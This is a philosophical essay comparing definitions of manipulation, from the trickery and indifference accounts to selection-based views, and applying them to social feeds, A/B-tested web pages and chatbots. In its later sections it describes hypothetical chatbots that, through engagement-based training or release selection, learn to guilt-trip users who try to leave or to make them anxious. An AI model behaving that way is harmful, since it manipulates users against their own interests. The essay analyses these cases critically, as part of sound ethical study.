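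Noggle's standard for attention suggests that a pupil who takes the salad because it is at eye level reasons badly, by letting its position count for more than its taste or nutritional value. Klenk replies that the manager aims only at salad-eating, and that bad reasoning is at most a side effect. But by the test of failure, on which Bob did not intend to wreck Alice's car, the manager does intend position to sway the pupils, as his means, because his plan would fail if it didn't. Whether he manipulates them by his own standards then depends on whether he regards that influence as a fault in their thinking. He does manipulate them if he believes that people ought to choose lunch on its merits, but not if he thinks that grabbing whatever is nearest is a perfectly good way to choose.

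Defenders of nudges often say that the manager has to put something at eye level, so he can't be blamed for choosing what. Noggle compares this with a crowded underground train, where passengers can't avoid bumping into each other. Jones, on his way to a job interview, uses the crush to bump a rival candidate out of the door as it closes. Some bumping was unavoidable, but that doesn't excuse him. The comparison shows that an influence can be objectionable because somebody chose it on purpose, but not that the manager's choice is manipulative.

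In 2018 Noggle proposed using different standards for different purposes. We should use a person's own ideals to decide whether that person was guilty of acting manipulatively, but objective ideals might work better for deciding whether health workers should use nudges. It would be odd, for example, for a school board to set its cafeteria policy by asking each manager what he thinks about choosing lunch. Werner objects that nothing then connects the two uses of the word, so a practice could be manipulative for a regulator although nobody engaged in it ever manipulated anyone. A regulator could accept that, as regulators already do with dangerous products that nobody meant to be dangerous, but Noggle would no longer be offering a single definition.

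Klenk also doubts that trickery is always enough for manipulation. In one example, Kelly thinks there is ample evidence for voting for Joe Biden, but Bart trusts only sources that favour Donald Trump, so the evidence can't persuade him. Bart also loves donkeys and firmly believes that anybody associated with them deserves office. The donkey is the Democratic Party's emblem, so Kelly talks about donkeys until Bart decides to vote for Biden. Kelly is an internalist about justification, which means he thinks a belief needs support that the believer has access to. By his standards, Bart's new belief is correct but badly supported. The trickery account therefore counts this as manipulation, but Klenk isn't sure that it is.

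Most people would probably say that Kelly manipulated Bart, and Bart would have grounds for complaint if he found out. The case is difficult for the trickery account because, in Kelly's view, Bart has gone from a false belief that fit his evidence to a true one that doesn't. He has moved towards one ideal for beliefs and away from another, and the picture of levers gives no way to weigh one movement against the other. Werner argues that the account needs ideals for how people come to think and feel things, as well as for what they end up thinking and feeling. Noggle's recent definition includes such ideals by referring to mistakes in mental "processes", and under that wording what Kelly did with the donkeys counts as manipulation.

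### Influencers with terrible ideals

Werner's main objections concern people whose ideals for others are appalling. He imagines a racist school principal who speaks very condescendingly to a student from an oppressed group. The principal wants her to fear his own group because he sincerely believes that someone in her position should. He may also use a tone of voice that will stop her thinking for herself, and think that appropriate too. On Noggle's account, none of this is manipulative. That is believable while the principal is only frightening her, since he could be bullying her without manipulating her. It is less believable once he uses his voice to stop her thinking for herself, which other philosophers treat as a textbook case of manipulation.

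Werner then describes Egon, who is convinced that other people's minds are in their ideal state when they serve his interests. Egon flatters, deceives and plays on people's feelings, but he never leads anyone away from what he considers ideal, so on Noggle's account he never manipulates anyone. Noggle accepted a similar conclusion about children who sulk for attention they believe they deserve. But Werner sees Egon as an extreme case of an ordinary human bias. Most of us are inclined to think that what suits us is good for other people, and the stronger this inclination is, the less often we count as manipulative on Noggle's account, although one would expect the opposite.

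Noggle could partly defend his view by fixing the general standards, such as that beliefs should be true, and leaving the influencer to judge only how they apply. Werner thinks Noggle was probably concerned with disagreement about how to apply the standards originally. When Egon tells an investor that a worthless company is thriving, he knows the belief is false, even though he wants the investor to hold it, so on this version of the view he does manipulate the investor. The defence works less well for emotions. If Egon believes that everyone owes him gratitude, he thinks gratitude fits the situation, so playing on it would not count as manipulation.

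Werner also thinks that the account sometimes finds manipulation where there is none. Suppose that one day, out of professional habit, the principal treats the student with respect and answers her questions properly. He believes that she is better off uneducated, so by his own standards he is leading her astray, but nobody would call this manipulation. The objection works only if knowingly acting against one's ideals is enough for manipulation. Noggle's original definition requires an *attempt* to make the target fall short, and the principal isn't attempting that when he acts out of habit. He foresees that the student will learn something but doesn't aim at it, just as Bob foresaw the loss of the car without aiming at it.

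The account would give even a well-meaning person limited help. Noggle concedes that outsiders will find it hard to tell who is manipulating whom, and he recommends that people examine their own intentions. Werner asks what they should look for. An influencer has to identify the ideals she endorses *for the target*. If she asks what she would want in the target's place while keeping her own character, she may ignore what matters to the target. If she imagines having all of the target's values, she is using the target's ideals as the standard, which Noggle rejected. Anyone who tries to be considerate has this difficulty, so it hardly refutes the account, but Werner is right that the account doesn't resolve it.

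He adds that sincerity can't settle whether an influencer's beliefs are about the target's good at all. A book that matches the life of Aretha Franklin isn't a biography of David Hume, even if someone calls it one. Similarly, the principal's ideas about what is "good for" his student may be about his own wish for power. To conclude that they are, we have to judge how plausible the ideas are, which Noggle hoped to avoid.

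Defining ideals objectively would handle the cases of the principal and Egon. But then one person could manipulate another by moving her towards a state that both of them, after careful thought, sincerely believe to be ideal. Werner finds mixed accounts more promising. Barnhill's account is mixed because it adds a condition about the target's interests. Anyone defending a mixed account has to explain why its parts belong together and say what a person's interests are.

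### What the manipulator has in mind

Few manipulators think in terms of norms and ideals. *Interpersonal Manipulation* asks whether a manipulator must be aware of the fault he is aiming at, and whether he must be able to understand the relevant norms. Baron and Manne hold that people can manipulate without being aware of their aim. Ordinary cases support this view. A man may sigh loudly whenever his wife mentions going out, stop when she stays in, and honestly deny that he was trying to make her feel guilty. His sighs follow her plans closely enough to reveal a purpose he hasn't admitted to himself.

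The trickery account can allow for this, because people can try to do something without noticing that they are trying. It has more trouble with very young children. Noggle writes that it would be counterintuitive for a theory to make children incapable of manipulation, though some are too young for the complicated intentions that certain theories require. A two-year-old who cries harder when her grandmother comes in is trying to get sympathy. But she probably has no idea how much sympathy her bumped knee deserves, and without that idea she can't be trying to get too much.

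It is also unclear whether a manipulator has to want the target's state of mind to be faulty, or only to want a state of mind that happens to be faulty. Iago seems to relish Othello's error, but he is unusual. The car salesman would be just as happy if a buyer's pride in the more expensive model were reasonable, as long as she bought it. If manipulators had to want the fault itself, hardly anyone would count as one.

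The comparison with lying suggests a more sensible requirement. An employee who falsely tells his boss that his bus was late wants her to believe it, but he does not want the belief to be false and would much rather the bus had been late. His statement is a lie because he is trying to give her a belief that he thinks is false. Similarly, the salesman manipulates a buyer if he tries to make her feel pride that he considers unreasonable, whether or not its unreasonableness is useful to him.

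This version still requires a person to aim at a particular state of mind and to regard it as faulty. Mike fails the second condition because he thinks the guilt is justified. A salesman may fail both if he has learned that mentioning colleagues sells cars but has never wondered how it affects people. He wants the sale and does not care what state of mind leads the buyer to it. If he is a manipulator, the trickery account does not explain what makes him one.

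### A standard for the target

Dana's feed is in much the same position as that salesman. Suppose it stores estimates of how long each kind of user will stay after seeing each kind of post. It could then predict that party photographs will keep her scrolling, and it could even contain a number that tracks how lonely she is. Neither would be enough to count as manipulation on the trickery account, because nothing in the system would mark her loneliness as unfitting. The feed's designers might still manipulate her through it, if they built it to produce feelings they considered baseless.

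A strict defender of the account can conclude that such a feed does not manipulate anyone. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Noggle expects many readers to find that conclusion unappealing, and he mentions philosophers who say that machines manipulate in a looser sense or exert "manipulation-like" influence. Those phrases imply that something is wrong with what happens to Dana, but they do not specify which machines they apply to.

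Chatbots are less clear-cut. A language model has learned from many texts in which people argue about whether someone's guilt is reasonable, and it can usually generate the answer that nobody owes a computer program their company. So it may well represent how Dana ought to feel when she logs off. To count as manipulation by this definition, that representation would also have to affect what the chatbot does. The chatbot would have to aim at making her feel guilty while representing the guilt as unwarranted, roughly as a liar aims to instill a belief he thinks is false.

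On the trickery account, a system manipulates Dana only if it represents a standard for whether her beliefs are true and her feelings suit her situation, and tries to bring about a state of mind that falls short of that standard. The system's training objective is not such a standard. If it were, a chatbot trained to prolong conversations would have as its ideal a user who never leaves. The chatbot would then be like Egon, and nothing it did to keep Dana talking could count as manipulation.

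## Definitions by disregard for the target's reasons

If the car salesman who never wonders how his remarks affect people is a manipulator, the reason may be that he has too little concern for them. The philosopher Marcia Baron proposed this kind of explanation in *The Mens Rea and Moral Status of Manipulation* (2014). *Mens rea* is the legal term for the mental element of a crime. In Baron's view, the mental element of manipulation is that the manipulator intends to get another person to do something and has insufficient concern for her as an agent, meaning someone who makes up her own mind.

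The salesman meets both conditions. So does Mike, the father who guilt-tripped Janice into cancelling her holiday. On Baron's view, Mike manipulated her even though he sincerely thought she ought to feel guilty. He set out to make her cancel, and he kept up the pressure all weekend with little regard for the fact that the decision was hers.

The word "insufficient" implies that some amount of concern would be enough. A passenger who asks a stranger to move a bag off a seat gives hardly any thought to the stranger's capacity to decide, but the request doesn't call for more. How much concern a situation calls for is partly a moral question, so it is hard to establish that someone manipulated a person, in Baron's sense, without judging whether he treated her as he should have.

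### Motives that the manipulator doesn't notice

Kate Manne argues in *Non-Machiavellian Manipulation and the Opacity of Motive*, a chapter in the same 2014 collection as Baron's, that a manipulator, unlike the car salesman, may not know what he is trying to do. In her example, Joan gives extravagant gifts to relatives who neglect her. The gifts make the relatives feel guilty, and Manne thinks that making them feel guilty can be Joan's motive even if she isn't conscious of it.

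Someone who thinks manipulation requires a conscious plan could reply that Joan is merely generous and the guilt is an accident. That reply would be convincing if Joan gave equally lavish presents to a niece who visited every week. But if her presents became grander as visits became rarer, and shrank when people started to call, they would be hard to explain without mentioning the guilt.

Manne's other character, Neal, manipulates people while trying not to. For example, a man might resolve not to make his sister feel bad about Christmas, then tell her four times, in a tone he doesn't notice, that she mustn't worry about him being on his own. He has some concern for his sister as an agent, but it doesn't control his tone. If he manipulates her, then "insufficient concern" has to refer to how far a person's concern governs what he does, not how strongly he feels it.

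A manipulator can also care deeply about the target's happiness. *On Leaving Well Enough Alone*, a paper on well-meant manipulation, discusses the film *Amélie*, whose heroine secretly arranges other people's lives to make them happier. She convinces a widow that the husband who abandoned her had wanted to come back before he died. Amélie cares how the widow feels, but she treats the widow's view of her own marriage as something to rearrange. According to the paper, manipulators tend to see other people as playthings. Their behaviour must be intentional, but they need not have thought it through or understand their own motives.

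### Klenk's two conditions

Michael Klenk also defines manipulation by what the manipulator lacks, but more specifically. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, he argues that manipulators want a result and don't care whether their method reveals reasons to the target. He drops Noggle's requirement that the influencer try to degrade the target's beliefs, desires or emotions.

He expresses this as two conditions for influencing someone without manipulating them. The influencer's method must reveal reasons to the target, and the influencer must be someone who would have chosen a different method if this one had not. An influencer who fails either condition acts manipulatively.

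Suppose a friend wants Dana to try the Saturday walking group. The friend describes the people who go, which gives Dana a reason to join, and would have tried something else if the description had told Dana nothing useful. This friend meets both conditions. A second friend breaks the first condition. He gives Dana the same description because he expects it to work, and he would just as readily have told her that people were starting to find her stuck-up.

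Klenk adds the second condition because of an imaginary case in which you can communicate with Mr Spock, the logical *Star Trek* character, only through written proofs. Every method you have reveals reasons, so you cannot fail the first condition, yet Klenk thinks you could still manipulate Spock. The second condition doesn't help, though, because a proof reveals reasons to Spock. It doesn't seem to catch anyone else whom the first condition misses either. If someone uses a method that reveals nothing, we already know that he didn't switch to another.

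The conditions also count honest failures as manipulation. Suppose a chemistry teacher sincerely tries to explain why her pupils should wear goggles, but explains it so badly that nobody understands. Her method revealed no reasons, so she breaks the second condition, yet nobody would call her manipulative.

The definition in Klenk's 2021 article *(Online) manipulation: sometimes hidden, always careless* avoids this result. It says that a manipulator aims for someone to do, think or feel something by a certain method, and disregards whether the method reveals whatever reasons that person has for it. The teacher doesn't disregard this, but neither does a racist agitator who sincerely believes that his frightening pictures show people good reasons to be afraid. The two conditions would count him as a manipulator because the pictures reveal no such reasons, but the 2021 definition doesn't, and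 neither does Noggle's.

### From careless to indifferent

Klenk now calls this kind of influence "indifferent". His 2021 article calls it careless, and *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls it negligent. Both words suggest someone who doesn't try very hard, but a manipulator can be like Iago, whom Klenk's 2022 chapter describes as clever and highly deliberate, and negligent only about Othello's reasons. In *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024), Klenk explains that he gave up "careless" because it kept making people think of manipulators as lazy.

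The definition changed along with the name. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (Klenk 2024) defines manipulation as influence that aims to be effective, where the aim of revealing reasons does not explain the choice of means. Klenk credits Baron, Gorin and the philosopher Claudia Mills with related ideas. Because the influence must aim at something, the mud that misled Jane and the stranger who reminded Daniel of his ex-partner do not count as manipulative, although Klenk allows that an aim can be a function and need not be anyone's intention.

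The definition covers only how the influencer behaves, so the salesman acts manipulatively even if the buyer laughs at him. In the 2022 chapter, Klenk gives a separate account of being manipulated, in which an injustice must explain the target's behaviour or state of mind. Othello could still have complained about how he came to believe Desdemona was unfaithful even if she really had been.

"Indifferent" also suits Klenk's comparison of manipulation with bullshit, a technical term in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's work. A liar cares about the truth because he is trying to lead someone away from it, whereas a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true, as long as it makes the impression he wants. A manipulator resembles the liar on the trickery account and the bullshitter on the indifference account. Klenk regards bullshit as one variety of manipulation.

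The comparison with bullshit explains how someone could manipulate people with good arguments. A bullshitter sometimes says something true because it makes the best impression, and this doesn't make him any more honest. On this account, the candidate whose polls led her to make a sound case for cutting emissions is still manipulating voters. Klenk also sees indifference in much sharing of fake news, because people often share a story to show which group they belong to, whether or not it is true.

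However, Iago doesn't fit the comparison especially well, because he tells Othello what he knows to be false, as a liar does. Klenk would say that Iago cared only about his plan, and would have used the truth if it had enraged Othello equally well. That is plausible of most swindlers, and Klenk remarks that we rarely meet a fraudster who deceives for the sake of deceiving. But we can imagine an Iago who insisted on a false accusation because he wouldn't have enjoyed ruining Othello with the truth. He would be making sure that Othello didn't see his reasons, so he wouldn't be indifferent to them. Klenk's latest definition still counts him as a manipulator, since he doesn't choose his means in order to reveal reasons. The definition therefore requires only that the influencer lack the aim of revealing reasons, and "indifferent" describes most, but not all, of the people who lack it.

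### What it takes to reveal a reason

In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, a method reveals reasons if it makes a person more likely to do, think or feel what her reasons support, because she recognises those reasons. In Barnhill's example, a nurse's flirting gets a patient to take medicine he has excellent reason to take, but it doesn't reveal reasons because it doesn't help him see why he should take it.

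Pictures, insinuations and displays of emotion can reveal reasons, as arguments can. If Dana's sister cries on the phone, Dana may realise how much her own long silence has hurt, which a calm remark about missed calls might not have shown her. The tears then help Dana see a reason to ring more often. They would be manipulative if her sister had produced them because crying usually sways Dana.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein holds that an influence is manipulative to the extent that it fails to sufficiently engage or appeal to a person's capacity for reflection and deliberation. Klenk thinks this overstates the importance of reflection, because people often have good reasons to feel or do something without stopping to think. A passenger who yells at the driver to brake gives him no time to deliberate, but makes him aware of a good reason to brake.

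On this view, the words alone are not enough to identify manipulation. Klenk points out that "you promised to give it to me!" could be a guilt trip or a fair reminder. He also imagines a digital health assistant that looks at a user's purchases and outputs "You should be ashamed of yourself for ordering that meal". On the indifference account, whether this is manipulative depends on why the assistant produced it, though many people would call it manipulative at once. Shame could in principle draw the user's attention to a promise she made to herself, but a developer who chose shame because it changed more orders than advice did would not be choosing it to remind her of that promise.

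It remains unclear how much a method has to reveal. A truthful advertisement with an attractive photograph may tell a buyer one useful fact and distract her from several others. Klenk says that the idea of revealing reasons needs more work, and suggests looking to the philosophical literature on evidence and good deliberation.

### Testing the account

The indifference account easily handles most of the cases that were problems for the trickery account. Mark's threat to hurt himself and the cafeteria manager's arrangement of the salad both count as manipulation, because neither man chose his method to reveal reasons. In another of Klenk's cases, a politician makes sexist remarks because he expects his opponents' anger to put off undecided voters. The opponents are right to be angry, so he isn't trying to give them an unfitting emotion, but the remarks still count as manipulation because he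 chose them purely for their effect.

Klenk's definition also settles the case of Kelly and the donkeys, which Klenk left open. Kelly acted manipulatively by that definition because he chose a method that showed Bart none of the evidence for voting for Biden.

A person carrying boxes who shouts "Hold the door!" is a harder case. Klenk uses the shout only to illustrate influence with a purpose, and doesn't say whether it is manipulative. The shout does reveal a reason to hold the door, because the person ahead learns from it that someone behind him needs the door. But the shouter probably isn't thinking about his reasons. She wants the door held, and would be just as pleased if he held it because loud voices make him obey. So the shout seems to count as manipulation on a strict reading of the definition, which is hard to believe.

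Most people who shout "Hold the door!" would not shout "Fire!", even if that would keep the door open more reliably. They rule out some ways of hiding or distorting the other person's reasons, though they don't aim to reveal those reasons. That seems to be enough concern for the situation. The example suggests a weaker requirement than Klenk's. Under this weaker requirement, a person avoids acting manipulatively if she would give up a method on finding that it obscured the target's reasons. The shouter meets it, but a salesman who would keep using such a method does not.

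The honest advertiser who cares only about sales raises a similar problem. *Interpersonal Manipulation* mentions a marketer who puts up a poster describing the actual benefits of a new medicine. In Klenk's view, the marketer need not care about the goals of everyone who walks past, because caring about how one influences people is different from caring whether they get what they want. Given this distinction, a seller who wants people to buy for his own profit isn't automatically a manipulator.

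But the marketer still has to care about the method. If he chose the poster because it informs people, he meets the first condition. If he chose it because it sold more than a jingle, and would have used the jingle had it sold more, he doesn't. So two people could put up identical, entirely true posters, and only one would be acting manipulatively. This seems odd at first, but the comparison with bullshit makes it easier to accept, since a true sentence can be bullshit if the speaker didn't care whether it was true. The difference between the two marketers will also matter to customers once something misleading sells better.

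Sometimes the law allows marketers to present only a list of proven benefits. A marketer who cares only about sales is then in the same position as the person writing to Mr Spock, because every permitted method reveals reasons. Klenk's intuition about Spock implies that the marketer could still act manipulatively. A regulator might reasonably reply that this doesn't matter, since such rules protect customers without changing anybody's motives.

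In 2021 Klenk suggested applying the test to Headspace, a meditation app, by asking whether its designers would have chosen the "Mindful Moments" notifications if these had not revealed reasons for being mindful. He writes that the notifications would be manipulative if the answer is "no", but this looks like a slip. On his definition, the designers are indifferent to revealing reasons if the answer is "yes", because they would have sent the notifications anyway to keep people using the app.

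A mother who is late for nursery tells her three-year-old that the last one to the car is a rotten egg, and the child runs. The mother chose the race because it works, without thinking about helping the child understand punctuality. Klenk accepts that parents often manipulate young children like this. He doesn't think it is usually wrong, because young children can't yet grasp many of the reasons, and he adds that this is why parents should give more reasons as a child gets older. His moral conclusion is sensible, but it is less obvious that the race is manipulation at all, and some parents would call it a game.

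### Does it count too much?

Klenk raises this objection himself. On his definition, anyone who influences another person without caring whether the method helps that person see their reasons acts manipulatively. That includes many sellers, such as a shop assistant on commission who recommends the best kettle in the shop but would have recommended a worse one for a larger commission.

He replies that calling an influence manipulative doesn't mean that it is wrong, all things considered. An influence either is manipulative or isn't, but manipulation can be seriously wrong, slightly wrong or acceptable, depending on what people may expect of each other in the situation. Some reply of this kind is necessary because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a very broad definition combined with the claim that manipulation is always wrong leads to the radical conclusion that hardly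 any influence except rational persuasion is legitimate.

But this reply only answers the objection that Klenk's definition condemns too many people. If the objection is that the definition covers things that aren't manipulation, it doesn't help to say that those things are harmless. Klenk's definition should meet the standard he applies to others. He rejects the view that manipulation is hidden influence partly because many hidden influences aren't manipulation, and he warns that Kenton and colleagues' definition may cover so much that people lose sight of what manipulation is.

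The most awkward examples for these definitions come from friendship and marriage. *On Leaving Well Enough Alone* lists attempts to make someone laugh, cheer him up or soothe his feelings, and a husband who lights candles in the hope of seducing his wife. Few of these people are trying to reveal reasons. A man who tells a silly joke to a friend who has just failed an exam wants her to feel better, and would have offered her cake if the joke hadn't worked. Klenk says that lovers and bantering friends can manipulate each other legitimately. It would be more natural to say that the man isn't manipulating his friend at all.

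The paper also explains the innocent cases in another way. They aren't manipulation because the person whose feelings change is open to having this person change them in this way, and the influencer stays alert to whether she still is. The friend wants cheering up, and would let the man know if she didn't. On this view, a manipulator disregards what the target is willing to accept, rather than her reasons. This works well for candles and jokes, but less well for the candidate who gives sound arguments, because voters are willing to hear them, although they might be less willing if they knew why she had chosen them.

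A regulator might still prefer the indifference account to a narrower definition, because it covers a practice worth examining even where it turns out to be harmless. But calling a company's website manipulative would then be a much weaker accusation than most people take it to be, and the accuser would have to explain what was wrong with that particular website.

### Insufficient concern and absent concern

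Dana's feed selects party photographs because they keep people scrolling, with no concern for whether they give her a reason to stay up. The feed could be called indifferent, but people use that word in two senses. A person who is indifferent to a beggar's request could have cared about it and doesn't, while calling the weather indifferent to a farmer's needs means only that no concern exists.

Baron's "insufficient concern" requires the first sense. Concern is insufficient when there should be more of it, and it is hard to see how that could be true of weather, or of a program that cannot care about anybody. Klenk's earlier formulations suggest the same sense. *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes manipulators as violating a norm of care, and only something the norm applies to can violate it. To "disregard" someone's reasons, as in the 2021 definition, also seems to require a mind. But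 under the 2024 definition, if a system's outputs have the function of keeping Dana online, and revealing reasons plays no part in how the system selects them, the influence is manipulative whether or not anything in the system could have cared.

There is a good argument that a lack of concern for the target's reasons is enough for manipulation. Klenk's definition covers the Iago who insists on falsehood, and he does not have an attitude of not caring, so the definition does not depend on that attitude. A person who cared only about session length would also choose the same photographs as the feed, with the same effect. Dana would have little reason to mind one more than the other, unless she wanted someone to blame.

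The argument against it is that too many things lack this concern. An alarm clock's function is to influence its owner, and its noise wakes her without showing her any reason to get up. If a mindless thing manipulates people whenever it influences them for a purpose and can't aim to reveal reasons, then alarm clocks manipulate people. Klenk came close to drawing this conclusion about computers in 2021. He wrote that most artificially intelligent machines could not comprehend causes, let alone reasons, and that this might in principle prevent them from influencing anyone without manipulation. That premise is now outdated, since chatbots routinely write explanations of both, but his worry doesn't depend on it. A chatbot can give a good explanation of Dana's reasons for going to bed even if helping her see them isn't why it produces the explanation.

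By 2024 Klenk saw it as a problem for his view that generative AI might turn out to be necessarily manipulative. He thinks some uses of these systems are legitimate and others are not, and a definition that counted every use as manipulative would not help tell them apart. According to *On Leaving Well Enough Alone*, by contrast, an action is manipulative only if it comes from a manipulative person or someone in a manipulative frame of mind, and anything else can only resemble manipulation. On that view, neither the feed nor any other program without a frame of mind ever manipulates Dana.

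The difficulty is smaller if lacking a mind doesn't automatically mean lacking concern. Suppose developers asked users the next day whether a notification had helped them decide what to do, and trained a system to send more notifications like the ones that had. Whether a notification revealed reasons would then affect whether the system sent it, at least as far as users' answers could be trusted. The system wouldn't care about anyone, but its training would partly play the role that concern plays in a considerate person. Dana's feed has no such substitute for concern, so the two systems differ even though neither has a mind. The comparison also helps with the alarm clock, because its owner chose the noise herself, knowing why she would want to get up, and nothing about the clock keeps those reasons from her.

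A system can also lack concern entirely while the people who use it have insufficient concern. Klenk takes an example from the designer Harry Brignull, who describes software that tests several versions of a web page and automatically adopts the most successful one. A shopkeeper who switches it on may end up with a page that makes it exhausting to cancel a subscription. She never intended to trick anybody, so on the trickery account she has done nothing manipulative. But her concern for her customers was insufficient, because she wanted more sales, didn't care how the software got them, and could have looked at the page. To show that she was at fault, one would have to argue that she should have checked the page, but to show that the software lacked concern, one would only have to find out how it chose the page.

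## Influence that occurs because it works, with or without a mind

The way software chose a web page explains why customers see that page and not another. The philosophers Jessica Pepp, Rachel Sterken, Matthew McKeever and Eliot Michaelson include this kind of explanation in their definition of manipulation. In "Manipulative Machines", a chapter of Jongepier and Klenk's *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*, they start from a target-side idea close to Wood's, that manipulative behaviour tends to influence people in ways that bypass their rational decision-making. They add the explanation condition, which requires that the behaviour occur partly because it tends to influence people in this way.

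The mud that sent Jane around an imaginary crack does not meet the condition, because it would have dried on the same spot in a town without superstitions. The stranger who reminded Daniel of his ex-partner does not meet it either, because her appearance has nothing to do with how he is likely to react. The condition also distinguishes between Dana's two feeds, because the time-ordered one would have shown her the party photographs even if such photographs had never kept anyone scrolling.

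### People, jingles and an advertising algorithm

The condition doesn't mention awareness, so it can cover people who don't notice what they are doing. Suppose a husband sighs whenever his wife talks of going out. If she had gone out cheerfully every time, he would probably have stopped, so he sighs partly because sighing works, whatever he believes about it. Manne's Joan is similar if her presents grew because a relative or two kept visiting out of guilt. Another man, who has a bad back, groans whenever he gets up to fetch his wife's coat, and she stays in as often as the first man's wife does. He isn't manipulating her, because he would groan even if it had no effect on her.

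The influence of an advertising jingle depends less on anyone's intent. Suppose an agency plays twenty tunes to a panel and keeps the one that people can't stop humming. Shoppers later pick up the soap because the tune is in their heads. The composer may simply have liked the tune, but it is on the air because of its effect on shoppers. An abstract by the legal scholar Tamara Piety, published by Public Citizen, describes real advertisers as working in roughly this way, testing their tactics in the field by trial and error.

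Baron's reply to such cases is that advertisers manipulate people but the institution of advertising does not. This fits the agency well, because somebody there decided to keep the tune, meant to sell soap and had little concern for how shoppers make up their minds. It fits less well if the composer wrote a tune she liked, a clerk reordered whichever advertisement had sold the most soap, and over the years the catchy ones outlasted the others. Shoppers would be in the same position, but it would be hard to find a person who manipulated them.

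In a post on Cardiff University's blog, Pepp and her co-authors invent a case in which an engineer at Instagram trains a system to find videos and advertisements that will interest people, measuring interest by how long they watch and how often they click. The system ends up showing Americans of every political persuasion videos that urge insurrection, alongside advertisements for guns. Some viewers like the videos, and others find them repulsive but can't look away. The engineer did not foresee this.

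This system meets the explanation condition, although someone could object that it shows the videos because people watch them, not because people watch them against their better judgment. It counts minutes, and an hour that a viewer chose after careful thought scores the same as an hour she regrets. But the condition requires only that the bypassing be part of the explanation, and the regretted minutes also raised the score. If frightened viewers had watched only as long as they would have chosen to on reflection, the videos would have scored lower and the system would have shown fewer of them.

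### Functions that nobody assigned

Klenk similarly argues that an influence is not accidental if its function of affecting people explains it, whether or not anybody intended that function. One of his examples is the "roach motel", a website that makes it easy to start a subscription and hard to cancel. The function of the design is to lock customers in. People at a company sometimes admit to a purpose, as when Facebook's former president Sean Parker said that its makers had knowingly exploited a weakness in human psychology. Even then, Klenk thinks the link between their intention and the effect on a particular user is tenuous.

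A theory of functions has to distinguish a thing's function from its other effects. A heart pumps blood, for example, but it also makes a thumping noise. In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright proposed, roughly, that an effect of a thing is its function if the thing is there because it has that effect. People have hearts because their ancestors' hearts pumped blood and kept them alive long enough to have children, and the noise made no difference. Ruth Millikan and others developed the idea into a theory of selected functions, in which a trait's function is the effect that led earlier instances of it to be copied. A trait can therefore have a function that no one planned. Some orchids have flowers that resemble female bees because male bees tried to mate with earlier flowers like these and carried the pollen away.

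The part about copying matters because it excludes cases like one that Christopher Boorse used to criticise Wright. Boorse imagined a laboratory hose that leaks gas and knocks out the scientist who was about to mend it. The leak persists because it knocked him out, but nobody would say that knocking out scientists is its function. If the explanation condition required only that an influence persist because of its effect, the leak would count as manipulating him, since it bypasses his reason and persists because it does. If the condition requires selection, the leak doesn't meet it, because no earlier leak produced this one by having the same effect.

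Selection also has to be *for* the effect in question. The philosopher Elliott Sober illustrates this with a toy that sorts balls by dropping them through holes of different sizes. The smallest balls happen to be green, so only green ones reach the bottom, but the toy selects them for being small. Dana's feed selects photographs for the minutes they add. If they add minutes by making people lonely, the feed has also selected them for making people lonely, although no one measured loneliness. If people scroll out of curiosity and feel lonely afterwards, the feed has not selected for loneliness, just as the toy does not select for green. The company could find out which is true by checking whether photographs that arouse as much curiosity but less loneliness, such as pictures of friends' new kitchens, add as many minutes.

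### Testing, training and retraining

The plainest case of selection without a plan is a self-testing web page, an example Klenk takes from Harry Brignull. The software runs A/B tests, which show each visitor version A or version B at random, and publishes the winner. In Cardiff University's *Unravelling the Complexity of Manipulation Theories* (2024), Klenk notes that the winner can be full of exploitative tricks, known as dark patterns, although the designer wanted only a "good" page. Brignull's book, *Deceptive Patterns* (2023), opens with a congressional hearing at which Representative Lisa Blunt Rochester defined dark patterns as "intentionally deceptive user interfaces". That definition excludes the tricks on this page because the designer did not intend to deceive anyone.

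The page meets the explanation condition if it won because of the tricks. If version B won because a few rich customers happened to see it, then B is live because of luck. Customers who can't find the cancel button are no better off, but it would be wrong to say that the page hides the button because hiding it works. If the software keeps testing and B keeps winning, luck becomes a less plausible explanation.

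Training a language model selects less directly, because it adjusts the model's internal numbers and so makes whole kinds of output more or less frequent. Suppose developers reward a chatbot for long conversations. It answers a goodbye with a remark about being left alone, the user stays, and training makes such remarks more common. By the end of training, the chatbot guilt-trips people partly because guilt trips kept people talking. If the reward came instead from raters who read transcripts and found the remark touching, such remarks spread because of their effect on raters, and any effect on users is a by-product. The remarks may also come from the first stage of training, in which the model imitated human text. That text is full of guilt trips partly because they work on people, so some selection for influence did occur, but it happened among humans.

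A firm can select for influence even if its training objective doesn't reward it. For example, a firm might train ten versions of a chatbot to give accurate answers, release the one whose users come back most often, and start from that version the next time. If users return more often to versions that make them slightly anxious, the chatbot will make users more anxious with each release, even though an engineer who examined any single training run would find nothing that rewarded anxiety.

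The manipulator in these cases is whatever directs the selected behaviour at the target. We say that the orchid seduces bees, not that natural selection does. In the chatbot's case the manipulator is the trained model, since the training procedure never talks to Dana. In the Cardiff University post, Pepp and her co-authors also identify the algorithm as the manipulator in the Instagram case. The website is less clear, because a page by itself does very little. It is more natural to treat the page and the software that keeps revising it as one system, and Dana's feed is such a system if it goes on learning from her.

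With the ten versions, the firm is the best candidate for the manipulator, because the selection favours a release and the firm makes the releases. Its staff also see the figures, so they resemble the advertisers in Baron's reply far more than the Instagram engineer does. Some writers doubt that the question of who manipulated us always has an answer. Jongepier and Klenk wonder whether it makes sense to ask it about online manipulation, and a chapter in their collection by Cappuccio, Sandis and Wyatt treats manipulation that maximises engagement as emergent, more like collective action than anything one agent intends.

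Calling the model the manipulator needn't excuse the firm. Pepp and her co-authors conclude that companies must take proper precautions with potential manipulators before releasing them. Klenk draws a comparison with an army, where doubts about whether soldiers are responsible don't excuse their superiors. He accepts that some questions about blame may have no satisfactory answer when people are manipulated without a manipulator, but he thinks the duty to prevent such manipulation matters more. His account of these cases is very broad, though. Because he defines manipulated behaviour by the injustice that explains it, he concludes that underpasses built too low for some citizens to reach a public beach manipulate them. It seems better to call this exclusion, since a low bridge keeps people out much as a locked gate does.

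### Outputs that nothing selected

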